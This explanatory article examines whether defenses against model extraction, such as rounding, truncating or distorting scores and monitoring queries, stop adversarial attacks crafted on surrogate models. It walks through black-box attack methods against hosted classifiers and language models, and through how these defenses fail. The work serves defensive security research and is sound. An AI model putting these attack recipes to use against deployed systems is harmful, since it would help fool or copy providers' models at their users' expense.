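# Do defenses against model extraction stop adversarial attacks built on surrogate models?

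## What is a surrogate-based attack, and what do anti-extraction defenses protect?

A surrogate-based attack is a way to fool a machine-learning model that the attacker cannot look inside. The attacker builds a stand-in, the surrogate, finds inputs that it gets wrong, and sends those inputs to the real model, the target. Companies that sell access to their models already try to prevent copying, which researchers call model extraction. These defenses may not stop surrogate-based attacks, even though such attacks usually start with a copy of some kind, because an attacker who only wants misleading inputs may get by with a much poorer copy than a thief who wants a working product.

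The misleading inputs are adversarial examples: inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, print two pictures that look to a person like the same stop sign, one of which a neural network classifies as a yield sign. To find such an alteration efficiently, an attacker normally uses the inside of the model. With the model's parameters in hand, the attacker can compute a gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest recipes, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction:

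$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, c(F, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $F$ the model, and $c$ a cost function that measures how wrong $F$ is on $x$. A larger $\varepsilon$ fools the model more often but makes the change easier for a person to notice. Text has no pixels to change, so He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, used the gradient to find the words that matter most to a classifier and then put typos into them. With chatbots, the attacker often wants instead to get around the provider's restrictions on what the model will produce, an aim that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists as "misuse enablement".

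Most commercial models do not reveal their gradients. A customer's software uses them through an API, which accepts an input and returns an answer, often for a fee per query. The answer may be a hard label (only the top choice), a list of confidence scores, or a passage of text. An attacker with only this access can work on the target directly, changing an input a little after each answer until the target errs. NIST reports that recent methods of this sort typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, the attacker can calculate gradients on a model they own.

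### The three steps

Papernot and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the second option in practice. They uploaded a standard set of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, which trained a classifier on them and kept its design and parameters hidden. The classifier reached 94.97% accuracy and returned only hard labels.

The researchers first queried the target for labels. In one version of the experiment, they started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They then trained a surrogate on the labeled digits. In each round that followed, they shifted every image in the direction to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, had the target label the new images, and trained the surrogate again from scratch. After six rounds, the training set held about 6,400 labeled images. The researchers then used the fast gradient sign method to craft adversarial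 examples on the surrogate and sent them to MetaMind.

The target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples crafted on the first surrogate at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The researchers say a change of this size does not stop a person from reading the digit. That surrogate was only 67.00% accurate. A second surrogate, which started from 150 digits from the standard test set, reached 81.20% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the examples crafted on it. Papernot and colleagues' method aims to reproduce the target's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, with as few queries as possible, not to build an accurate classifier. The same year, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported misclassification rates of 96.19% for a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google, with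 800 queries.

The third step works only because adversarial examples transfer, meaning an input built to fool one model often fools another that does the same task.

The first two steps are much the same against a language model, except that the answers are text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) benchmarked extraction methods in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks*. In their standard setting, they sent 1,000 prompts to a 70-billion-parameter target and trained an 8-billion-parameter surrogate on the replies. The queries can be cheap. Labeling enough blog posts to copy one small text classifier would cost $7.10 at Google's prices, by He and colleagues' estimate.

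Papers use many names for these two models. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), lists "victim" and "oracle" among the synonyms for the target, and "substitute", "knockoff" and "clone" among those for the surrogate.

### Theft and reconnaissance

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) bases its account of extraction on two motives for copying a model. A thief has an economic motive and wants a model that does the job without paying for the data, computation and expertise that went into the original. An attacker on reconnaissance wants the copy for a later attack, such as crafting adversarial examples or finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

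The two motives call for different measures of success. The thief cares about accuracy, the share of inputs that the surrogate gets right. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and a surrogate $\hat f$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

The attacker on reconnaissance cares about fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the target $f$, right or wrong:

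$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

A surrogate's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the target because real targets make mistakes. Suppose a target gets 90 of 100 images right. One surrogate matches it on every image, including all ten mistakes, so it has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. Another gets five of those ten images right and repeats the other five mistakes, which gives it 95% accuracy and 95% fidelity. A thief would prefer the second surrogate, but an attacker would prefer the first, because the target's mistakes are part of what the attacker needs to know.

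Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher fidelity makes the later attack more effective because more adversarial examples built on the surrogate also work on the target. They add that researchers usually measure fidelity on ordinary inputs, whereas someone crafting adversarial examples needs the two models to agree on altered ones. A surrogate could agree with its target on nearly every normal photograph and still have its decision boundary in the wrong place near those photographs.

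NIST partly supports the idea that defenses against model extraction also protect against later attacks. It observes that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, and concludes that preventing it "can mitigate downstream attacks" that depend on knowing the target's architecture and weights. But the MetaMind attackers never learned their target's architecture or weights. They had a rough model of its behavior, and keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent an attacker from building one.

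### What the defenses are for

Providers have three main kinds of defense against extraction. They can alter outputs by rounding scores, adding noise or rewriting text, so that a copy trained on them learns badly. They can monitor queries for patterns that look like extraction and block or throttle the account. They can also use their terms of service to forbid training other models on the outputs.

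All three exist mainly to prevent theft. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) about other laboratories' use of its models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, which laboratories apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. But it complained that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had breached its terms by making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. Anthropic describes the harm as a loss of capabilities to competitors.

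Research on defenses mostly has the same focus. *Caliber* (2026), a method that degrades the scores returned to a suspicious account by a set amount, assumes an attacker who wants a surrogate whose outputs differ as little as possible from the target's, and counts the defense as successful if the surrogate is no longer usable. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers ten defenses. Three try to make the answers less useful as training material and are scored by how far the surrogate's capability and fidelity fall. Another three inspect queries and are scored by how well they distinguish extraction traffic from ordinary use. The other four help an owner show afterwards that a suspect model was derived from the target, which may be useful in a dispute but leaves the attacker with the copy. None of these evaluations measures whether an adversarial example crafted on the surrogate fools the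 target.

One reason for this gap is how surveys of model extraction select papers. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues left out papers that use extraction only as a step toward another attack. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and excluded work that measured only transfer, because it differs from theft in purpose and evaluation. That is sensible for a review of theft, but it means that research on stealing models has developed partly separately from research on attacking them through surrogates. A defense can therefore be well regarded as protection against theft without anyone having tested it against surrogate-based attacks.

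### What it would mean to stop the attack

The transfer rate measures the attack directly. It is the share of adversarial examples crafted on a surrogate that also fool the target. Papernot and colleagues count every example they craft, including any that failed on the surrogate, while the formula in the 2025 review includes only examples that fooled the surrogate. The size of the alteration matters even more. In one of the 2016 experiments, a change of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gave a transfer rate of 22.35% and a change of 0.5 gave 85.22%, with the surrogate trained in the same way. The 2025 review found twelve papers that reported transfer, with maximum alterations from 0.01 to 0.9, and concluded that those scores don't allow a fair comparison of stealing methods. A transfer rate is therefore meaningful only when compared with another from the same target, inputs and recipe.

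A second necessary comparison is with an attacker who never queries the target. This attacker trains a model on other data for the same task and uses it to craft adversarial examples, some of which will work on the target. The transfer rate from such a model is the independent baseline. It is above zero because separate models that learn the same task tend to have overlapping decision boundaries, as several of the papers that NIST reviews have observed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes an attacker who relies on this kind of transfer as partly relying on luck. An attacker can put effort into improving the odds by training on the target's own answers.

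That improvement is all that a defense against extraction can take away. With $T_0$ for the transfer rate when the target has no defense, $T_d$ for the rate with the defense in place, and $T_b$ for the independent baseline, the share of the attacker's gain that the defense removes is

$$\text{share of gain removed} = \frac{T_0 - T_d}{T_0 - T_b}$$

A value of 1 means that the target's answers no longer help the attacker, which is the strongest sense in which a defense of this kind can "stop" the attack. A value of 0 means that the defense made no difference, and a negative value means that it increased transfer. For example, a defense might reduce the share of adversarial examples that work from 80% to 60%. If an independent model would have achieved 50%, the defense has removed 20 of the 30 points that the attacker gained from the target's answers, or two thirds. If an independent model would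 have achieved only 10%, the defense has removed 20 of 70 points, or 29%. A paper that reports only the fall from 80% to 60% doesn't give enough information to distinguish these cases.

The baseline is a floor because the attacker can always ignore the target's answers and use an independent model. Rounding, noise and query monitoring affect what the attacker learns from the API, but they do not move the target's decision boundary. Suppose a defense distorts the outputs so badly that the surrogate does worse than an independent model, so that $T_d$ falls below $T_b$ and the ratio exceeds 1. The attacker can find this out by sending the target a few trial inputs from each source, then switch to the independent model and get back to $T_b$. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers of this type, who send the target no queries while they craft their examples, so changes to its outputs do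 not affect the crafting. To push transfer below the baseline, a provider has to make the target itself harder to fool or recognize and refuse adversarial inputs. One way to make it harder to fool is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Both approaches are defenses against adversarial examples, and a provider could adopt either one even if model theft were not a concern.

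The baseline also depends on the attacker. Papernot and colleagues designed their method for attackers without a large labeled dataset, reasoning that many attackers cannot collect tens of thousands of labeled examples. For these attackers, the baseline is low and the target's answers help a lot. For an attacker who can download a strong public model trained for the same task, the baseline may already be close to $T_0$. A point or two of measurement noise can then change the ratio greatly, and if the two rates are equal, the ratio is undefined because the defense has no gain to remove.

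## How closely must a surrogate match its target for attacks to transfer?

An adversarial example crafted on a surrogate works on the target if the same change pushes both models toward an error. The two models therefore have to respond similarly to small changes around the inputs that the attacker alters. The surrogate doesn't have to perform the task well or match the target's output on every input. Its accuracy and fidelity on ordinary inputs are only indirect evidence of this similarity.

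### The first-order argument

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out this condition for small changes. Let $\ell(x)$ be the target's loss on an input $x$, a number that grows as the target moves away from the correct label, and let $\hat\ell(x)$ be the surrogate's loss on the same input. If the attacker adds a small change $\delta$, the target's loss becomes approximately

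$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)$$

The attacker would like to choose $\delta$ using $\nabla\ell$, the target's gradient, but has only the surrogate's gradient $\nabla\hat\ell$. So the attacker picks the $\delta$ that raises the surrogate's loss the most within some size limit. If the limit is on the overall length of the change, $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, the best choice is a step of length $\varepsilon$ straight along $\nabla\hat\ell$. The target's loss then rises by

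$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who could see inside the target would have $\theta = 0$ and would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_2$, so the cosine is the fraction of that maximum which the surrogate delivers. At a cosine of 0 the step does nothing to the target, and at a negative value it makes the target more secure in the correct answer. The length of the surrogate's gradient drops out of the formula. A surrogate can be much more or much less confident than its target without any cost to the attacker.

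The fast gradient sign method gives the best step under a different limit, which lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. The target's loss then rises by

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial\hat\ell}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel adds to the sum if the two models agree on whether brightening it raises the loss, and subtracts the same amount if they disagree. The size of the surrogate's gradient at that pixel doesn't matter. An attacker using this method therefore needs a surrogate whose gradient signs match the target's, especially on the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

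Transfer also depends on the length of the target's own gradient, $\|\nabla\ell\|_2$, which the choice of surrogate doesn't affect. A target with steep gradients is easy to fool using any reasonably aligned surrogate. But a well-aimed step can raise the loss without changing the label if the input is far from the decision boundary.

### An example with two features

Suppose a target model with two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, classifies an input as positive whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, so its weights are (1, 1). Two surrogates of the same form have weights (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3. To turn a positive input negative, the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one.

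| Surrogate weights | Angle to the target's weights | Share of inputs on which the models disagree | Attacker's step on a positive input | Fall in the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 33.7° | 19% | (−0.3, −0.3) | 0.6, the maximum possible |
| (1, −0.2) | 56.3° | 31% | (−0.3, +0.3) | 0 |

The disagreement figures assume inputs spread evenly in all directions around the origin. Both decision boundaries are straight lines through the origin, so the models disagree in the two wedges between them. The share of inputs in those wedges is the angle of each wedge divided by 180°.

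All three models classify the input (0.2, 0.2) as positive, and the target gives it a score of 0.4. The step from the (1, 0.2) surrogate moves the input to (−0.1, −0.1), where the target's score is −0.2, so the target classifies it as negative. The step from the (1, −0.2) surrogate moves the input to (−0.1, 0.5), which that surrogate classifies as negative, but the target's score is still 0.4.

If the target's answers are taken as correct, the first surrogate is wrong on about one input in five, but it still gives the attacker the same step as the target's own weights would. A surrogate can also match the target on all real data and be useless for the attack. Suppose the two features always have the same value in real data, much as neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar ones, so every real input has the form $(t, t)$. The target scores it $2t$ and the (1, −0.2) surrogate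 scores it $0.8t$, so the two always agree. This surrogate has 100% accuracy and 100% fidelity on real data, but its attack step doesn't change the target's score. Testing on real data compares the models only where the two features are equal, and the attack step makes them unequal.

The exact zero depends on limiting the change to each feature separately and on having only two features. If the limit were on the overall length of the change, the (1, −0.2) surrogate would still achieve 55% of the maximum effect (cos 56.3°), against 83% for the other surrogate. Each handwritten digit in the experiments below has 784 pixels, and a surrogate will usually have the right sign on some and the wrong sign on others, so its steps fall somewhere between useless and perfect.

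### Alignment without any queries

A surrogate's gradients can align with the target's just because both models learned the same task from similar data, which is why the independent baseline is above zero. Demontis and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900, using the ordinary labels, and repeated the procedure ten times. The models included linear classifiers, small neural networks and random forests.

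The researchers had full access to both models in every pair, so they could compute the cosine between the models' gradients and compare it with the attack's success. They measured success as the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack. This ratio rose with the cosine, and the relationship was statistically significant. A real attacker cannot run this check because the target's gradient is hidden, but a provider can train a test surrogate on its own API's answers and compute the cosine between the surrogate's gradients and the target's.

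Attacks also transferred better, on average, from simpler surrogates. For each type of model, the researchers compared a version trained with strong regularization, a penalty on complexity that produces a smoother function, with a version trained with little. A complex model's loss has many local peaks that depend on its particular training sample, and an example at one of those peaks may not be at a peak of the target's loss. Attacks from the smoother surrogates transferred about as well when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Experiments on Android malware, where the attacker could add features to an app but not remove any, gave the same main results, with one exception. Random forests, which had been easy to fool on the digits, were much harder to fool on malware.

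### What queries add

The target's answers can improve the alignment because they contain information about its gradient. If an API returns confidence scores, comparing two queries that differ slightly in one pixel shows how fast the score changes with that pixel, which is one component of the gradient. A surrogate trained on many scores has to reproduce such differences. Hard labels are less informative, since two nearby images with the same label show only that no boundary separates them.

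This is why the choice of queries matters so much to an attacker who gets only hard labels. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise, their surrogates failed to learn. Their successful method instead queries it with images shifted in the directions where the two models' slopes most need to agree.

The researchers uploaded handwritten digits to Amazon's and Google's services, which automatically trained the commercial classifiers on them. Each classifier was about 92% accurate. The surrogates were either neural networks or logistic regression models, which are much simpler linear classifiers. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ that each service misclassified. The 2,000-query attack refined the procedure by periodically reversing the direction of the shift and augmenting only a random subset of the images.

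| Queries to the target | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (refined) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a form of logistic regression, and the surrogate of the same type had almost no room left to improve after 800 queries. That surrogate was probably not a close copy. When the researchers attacked their own logistic regression target, the corresponding surrogate matched its labels on only 72% of test images after nine rounds, or 84% with the reversing shift. The experiments on Amazon and Google had no independent baseline, so they don't show how much of the 96% came from the queries.

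Papernot and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong correlation" between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate, but a larger comparison in the same paper points the other way. They based the conclusion on three surrogates of a traffic-sign classifier. Two reached 71.42% accuracy and the third, which started from half as many images, reached 60.12%, yet the third transferred about as well as the others or better. All three transfer rates lay between 64.24% and 69.03% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Three surrogates with three different architectures are weak evidence for a general claim. In the larger comparison, nine surrogate architectures were used to attack one digit classifier. Accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81% and the transfer rate from 43.48% to 75.74%. The correlation between them works out to about 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that has the target's own architecture.

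Among surrogates built by the same procedure against the same target, the more accurate ones tended to transfer better, presumably because accuracy and transfer both rise as the surrogate learns more about the target. This relation does not hold when the procedure changes. Papernot and colleagues varied how far each round shifted the images, which changed the surrogate's accuracy by no more than 3%. But tripling the shift cut the transfer rate at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ from 22.35% to 10.82%. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the difference shrank to about three percentage points, because an alteration that large fools the target even when its direction is poor.

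So no fixed rule predicts how much a defense reduces transfer from how much it lowers the surrogate's accuracy. The defense changes the training procedure, because the surrogate now learns from distorted answers, and only testing the resulting adversarial examples on the target can show how this affected the surrogate's gradients.

### Surrogates built without real data

The MetaMind attack needed at least 100 real digits to start. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. Its attacker has no images from the target's domain and trains the surrogate together with a generator, a network that turns random noise into synthetic images. The attacker sends each synthetic image to the target, trains the surrogate to give the same answer, and trains the generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the target still differ. As the surrogate learns to match the target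 on these images, the generator has to produce different ones.

Without a constraint, such a generator tends to produce images that the target assigns to only a few classes, so the surrogate learns little about the others. The researchers therefore gave the generator a separate branch for each class and penalized it when an image did not receive the intended label. Applying that penalty with the target's label would require the target's gradient, so they used the surrogate's label instead.

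As a strong, independent baseline, they compared the result with a network trained on the target's own training set, without any of the target's answers. The figures are for attacks on handwritten digits that count any wrong answer as a success. The average size of the alterations was nearly the same in each row.

| Method of crafting | Independent baseline | Surrogate trained on probabilities | Surrogate trained on hard labels |
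|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 59.72% | 69.76% | 35.74% |
| BIM, which repeats that method in small steps | 85.70% | 96.36% | 64.61% |
| PGD, another iterative method | 37.93% | 53.99% | 23.22% |
| C&W, which searches for a minimal change | 23.34% | 27.35% | 18.16% |

The surrogate trained on the target's probabilities beat the baseline by 4 to 16 points. The one trained on hard labels did worse than the baseline in every row, by 5 to 24 points, so an attacker who had the original training data would have done better to ignore the target. Targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, were a partial exception. There the hard-label surrogate beat the baseline by one or two points with two of the four methods, but lost by 9 or 10 points with the other two. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, credits DaST with beating the baseline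 on targeted attacks with the first two methods.

Even the weaker surrogate may help an attacker who doesn't have the training data. Zhou and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure platform, which misclassified 98.35% of their adversarial examples. They set no limit on queries, though, and trained the surrogate until it stopped improving. An attacker who pays for each query or has to avoid notice may not be able to send enough queries to match that result.

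### Fidelity on altered inputs

Agreement on altered inputs ought to be a better guide to transfer than agreement on ordinary ones. Jagielski and colleagues measured both in an experiment on how closely a surrogate can copy a model by training on its answers. The target classified small pictures of clothing with about 90% accuracy. The attacker knew the target's training images and training setup, and in some runs also knew the random numbers that set the target's starting weights and the order of its training data.

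The surrogates gave the same answer as the target on 93.1% to 93.7% of ordinary test images, 65.3% to 73.6% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method (with $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1), and 59.0% to 65.7% of random-noise images. Sharing the random numbers raised agreement on the altered images, but even in the best case the answers differed on more than a quarter of them. The researchers attributed this remaining disagreement to unpredictable rounding and ordering in the GPU's calculations.

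The altered images in this test were crafted on the target and then shown to the surrogate. An attacker does the reverse, so the 65% to 74% is not a transfer rate. A disagreement here may also mean that the surrogate gave either the correct label or a different wrong one. Still, the experiment confirms on a trained network that agreement on natural images doesn't guarantee agreement on altered ones, as the two-feature example shows by construction.

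The other extreme is a copy that matches the target everywhere. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this, up to small numerical errors, for networks with a single hidden layer. They calculated the target's weights instead of training the copy on labels. Each hidden unit in such a network switches on or off at particular inputs, where the slope of the output jumps. By querying along a line, the attacker can find these jumps and use each one to work out the weights that feed that unit. A short round of training then corrects the remaining errors.

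Adversarial examples crafted on these copies fooled the target 100% of the time, for networks of 50,000 to 400,000 parameters, with a maximum change of 0.1 per pixel for digits. The largest copy still disagreed with its target on 0.69% of ordinary test digits, which evidently did not make the attack less successful. Each copy took between about 600,000 and 4.8 million queries, and the method needs the target's raw scores to 64-bit precision. Jagielski and colleagues say that it fails if the provider perturbs the scores, leaves some out or returns only labels, and they list several obstacles to extending it to deeper networks. Defenses that reduce the precision of outputs can therefore prevent such a close copy, but the attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google did not need one.

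### When the target has had adversarial training

The formula for $\Delta\ell$ contains both the angle and the target's gradient, and adversarial training changes the gradient. Papernot and colleagues trained digit classifiers on adversarial examples of a fixed strength, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, using either the target's own gradients or a surrogate's.

| $\varepsilon$ in training | $\varepsilon$ in the attack | Errors on examples crafted on the target itself | Errors on examples crafted on the surrogate |
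|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, attacking with the surrogate's gradient worked better than attacking with the target's own, which the first-order argument rules out. That argument holds only for small steps, and 0.3 is nearly a third of the range from black to white. Training on weak adversarial examples had flattened the target's loss close to each image, so its gradient there no longer pointed toward the nearby errors, an effect called gradient masking. The surrogate had not been trained this way, and its gradient still pointed toward them. Defensive distillation, another defense of the period, failed in the same way. It stopped the fast gradient sign method when the attacker used the target's gradients but not when the attacker used a surrogate's. At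 realistic step sizes, then, a surrogate can be more useful to an attacker than one that matches the target's gradients exactly.

In the third row, by contrast, training at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ almost eliminated errors from the transferred attack at that strength, although the same examples fooled the surrogate 93.55% of the time. The result covers only a one-step attack of the kind used in training, and raising the attack strength to 0.4 brought back some of the errors.

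Adversarial training, which hardens a model against adversarial examples, may also make it somewhat easier to steal. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, extracted ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same classifiers by querying them with unrelated images. For photographs of house numbers, 15,000 queries produced a surrogate that agreed with the ordinary target on 57.50% of test images and with the best adversarially trained one on 65.83%. At 50,000 queries the gap narrowed to 84.84% against 87.37%. Across their experiments, copies of adversarially trained models reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of ordinary ones, sometimes with fewer queries.

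Khaled and colleagues did not test whether it also makes surrogate-based attacks easier, since they did not send examples crafted on their surrogates to the targets. They found that copies of adversarially trained models resisted adversarial examples better than copies of ordinary ones, and concluded that robustness passes from the target to the copy. However, they describe the test examples as crafted to fool the target. If so, part of the apparent robustness may be a failure of those examples to transfer from target to surrogate. A smoother copy might even help an attacker, since smoother surrogates were better for crafting examples in Demontis and colleagues' experiments. But the gain would have to be large to outweigh the robustness of a target that errs on barely 1% of the examples sent to it, as in Papernot and colleagues' third row.

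## How do rounding and perturbing outputs weaken a stolen model?

A provider can make its model harder to copy by returning less with each answer, or by returning scores that are partly false. Both approaches target the confidence scores, which let an attacker copy a model with fewer queries. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. With handwritten digits, a surrogate trained on scores agreed with its target on 97% of test images when the attacker had 300 images. A surrogate trained on hard labels needed 19,200 images, 64 times as many, to reach 96%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, where 4,800 queries with scores did as well as 19,200 without. Image-classification services charged $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries at the time, so withholding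 the scores raised the attacker's maximum bill on CIFAR-10 from $48 to $192.

Scores help because each one acts directly on the surrogate's weights. Let $y_k$ be the score that the target returns for class $k$, and $p_k$ the surrogate's own score for that class. The usual training loss is $H(y,p) = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$. Each training step then moves the surrogate's weights $\theta$ in the direction that Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, take as the starting point for their defense:

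$$-\nabla_\theta H(y,p) = \sum_k y_k\,\nabla_\theta \log p_k$$

Each class $k$ adds a term to the training step that moves the weights toward a higher score for that class, in proportion to $y_k$. A hard label leaves only one term, at full strength. Scores of 0.7 for "sparrow", 0.25 for "finch" and 0.05 for "crow" also teach the surrogate that this picture is much closer to the finches than to the crows. Mild or random distortion does little because the sum of these terms is linear in the scores. A small error in a score changes the step only slightly, and errors in opposite directions on similar images tend to cancel over the course of training.

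### Returning less

Rounding, the mildest measure, defeats the exact weight recovery of Jagielski and colleagues, which estimates slopes from the difference in output between two nearby points. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 and the points are a millionth apart. The outputs differ by 0.0000005, which is large enough to show up in 64-bit outputs. If the provider rounds to one decimal place, the two outputs are almost always identical and the estimated slope is zero. In the rare case where the outputs fall on either side of a rounding threshold, they differ by 0.1 and the estimated slope is 100,000. Moving the points further apart doesn't help, because the attacker needs to isolate one hidden unit at a time, and the line between the points then crosses places where other units switch on or off.

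Ordinary training of a surrogate doesn't depend on the digits that rounding removes. Rounding to one decimal place changes each score by at most 0.05, and so changes the strength of its pull on the surrogate during training by at most 0.05. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested rounding on four image classifiers, with an attacker who knew the target's architecture and could query it with 50,000 photographs from a public collection. Against a classifier for Caltech256, which covers 256 kinds of object, the best attack produced a surrogate with 83.00% accuracy when there was no defense and 81.76% when the provider rounded to one decimal place. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.86% to 87.37%.

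Rounding did more damage on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, where the loss was about five points. This is probably because most of the attacker's photographs don't show birds, so the target spreads its probability thinly over many species. Scores under 0.05 round to zero, so a prediction whose scores are all below that becomes all zeros.

Providers can also return only the highest few scores. Jagielski and colleagues tested this against a classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker sent it images from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes, and trained a surrogate on the outputs. The figures below show how often the larger of two surrogate architectures ranked the correct class of a test image in its top five.

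| Images the attacker used | Trained on ImageNet's own labels, no queries | Trained on all 1,000 of the target's scores | Trained on the top five scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 130,000 | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.00% |
| About 1.3 million | 93.70% | 94.26% | 94.21% |

Withholding 995 of the 1,000 scores made no difference beyond what chance could explain. A confident classifier gives nearly all of its probability to a few classes, so the missing scores would have had little effect. Querying a far better model gained this attacker only about a point over using ImageNet's own labels, partly because the attacker already had good data.

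Companies have commonly truncated the scores their models return. In 2022 Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's API returned only the top 2% of the model's scores, and that the API of AI21, another language-model company, returned only the top 0.03%. They consider truncation a drawback as well as a protection, because customers and outside researchers lose information about how certain the model is.

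The provider can go further and return only the hard label, the model's top answer. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, an attacker who simply trained on these labels got a surrogate with 72.47% accuracy on Caltech256 instead of 83.00%, and 49.10% on CUB200 instead of 71.28%. The service's own accuracy doesn't change, since the top answer is the same. But customers often use the scores for other purposes, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data. Tang and colleagues measured how well the top score separates familiar from unfamiliar images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With hard labels the result is always 0.5, because every answer has the same certainty.

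### Returning distorted scores

The idea behind distortion is to keep scores useful to customers while making them bad teaching material. Lee and colleagues' version, the reverse sigmoid, replaces each score $y_j$ with

$$\hat y_j = \alpha\Big(y_j - \beta\big(s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_j)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

where $s$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, $\beta$ sets the size of the distortion, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The formula lowers high scores and raises low ones. It also gives very different true scores the same returned value. With two classes, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, a prediction with 99.99% confidence and one with 75.4% confidence both come back as 0.709. The attacker can't tell which it was, and with $K$ classes there can be up to $2^K$ combinations to choose from.

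For a naive attacker making 19,200 queries, the defense lowered agreement between surrogate and target from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 2% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The service itself lost at most two points of accuracy on any of six datasets. Accuracy understates what customers lose, though, because the returned confidence can be far from the true one. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also limited the sum of the absolute changes to the scores over all classes, which can range from 0 to 2. When they allowed an average total change of 0.5, the reverse sigmoid raised the error of a surrogate trained on photographs similar to CIFAR-10 only from 9.0% to 9.3%.

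*Prediction poisoning*, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2019, aims at the training step itself. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, summarize it as a weighted average:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\eta$$

Here $f(x)$ is the target's true output and $\eta$ is a false set of scores. The provider chooses $\eta$ to maximize the angle between the training step the surrogate takes and the step it would have taken with the true scores. The provider cannot see the attacker's network, so it calculates the step on a proxy network of its own. Finding the best $\eta$ requires a separate backward pass through the proxy for every class, which is slow for a model with many classes.

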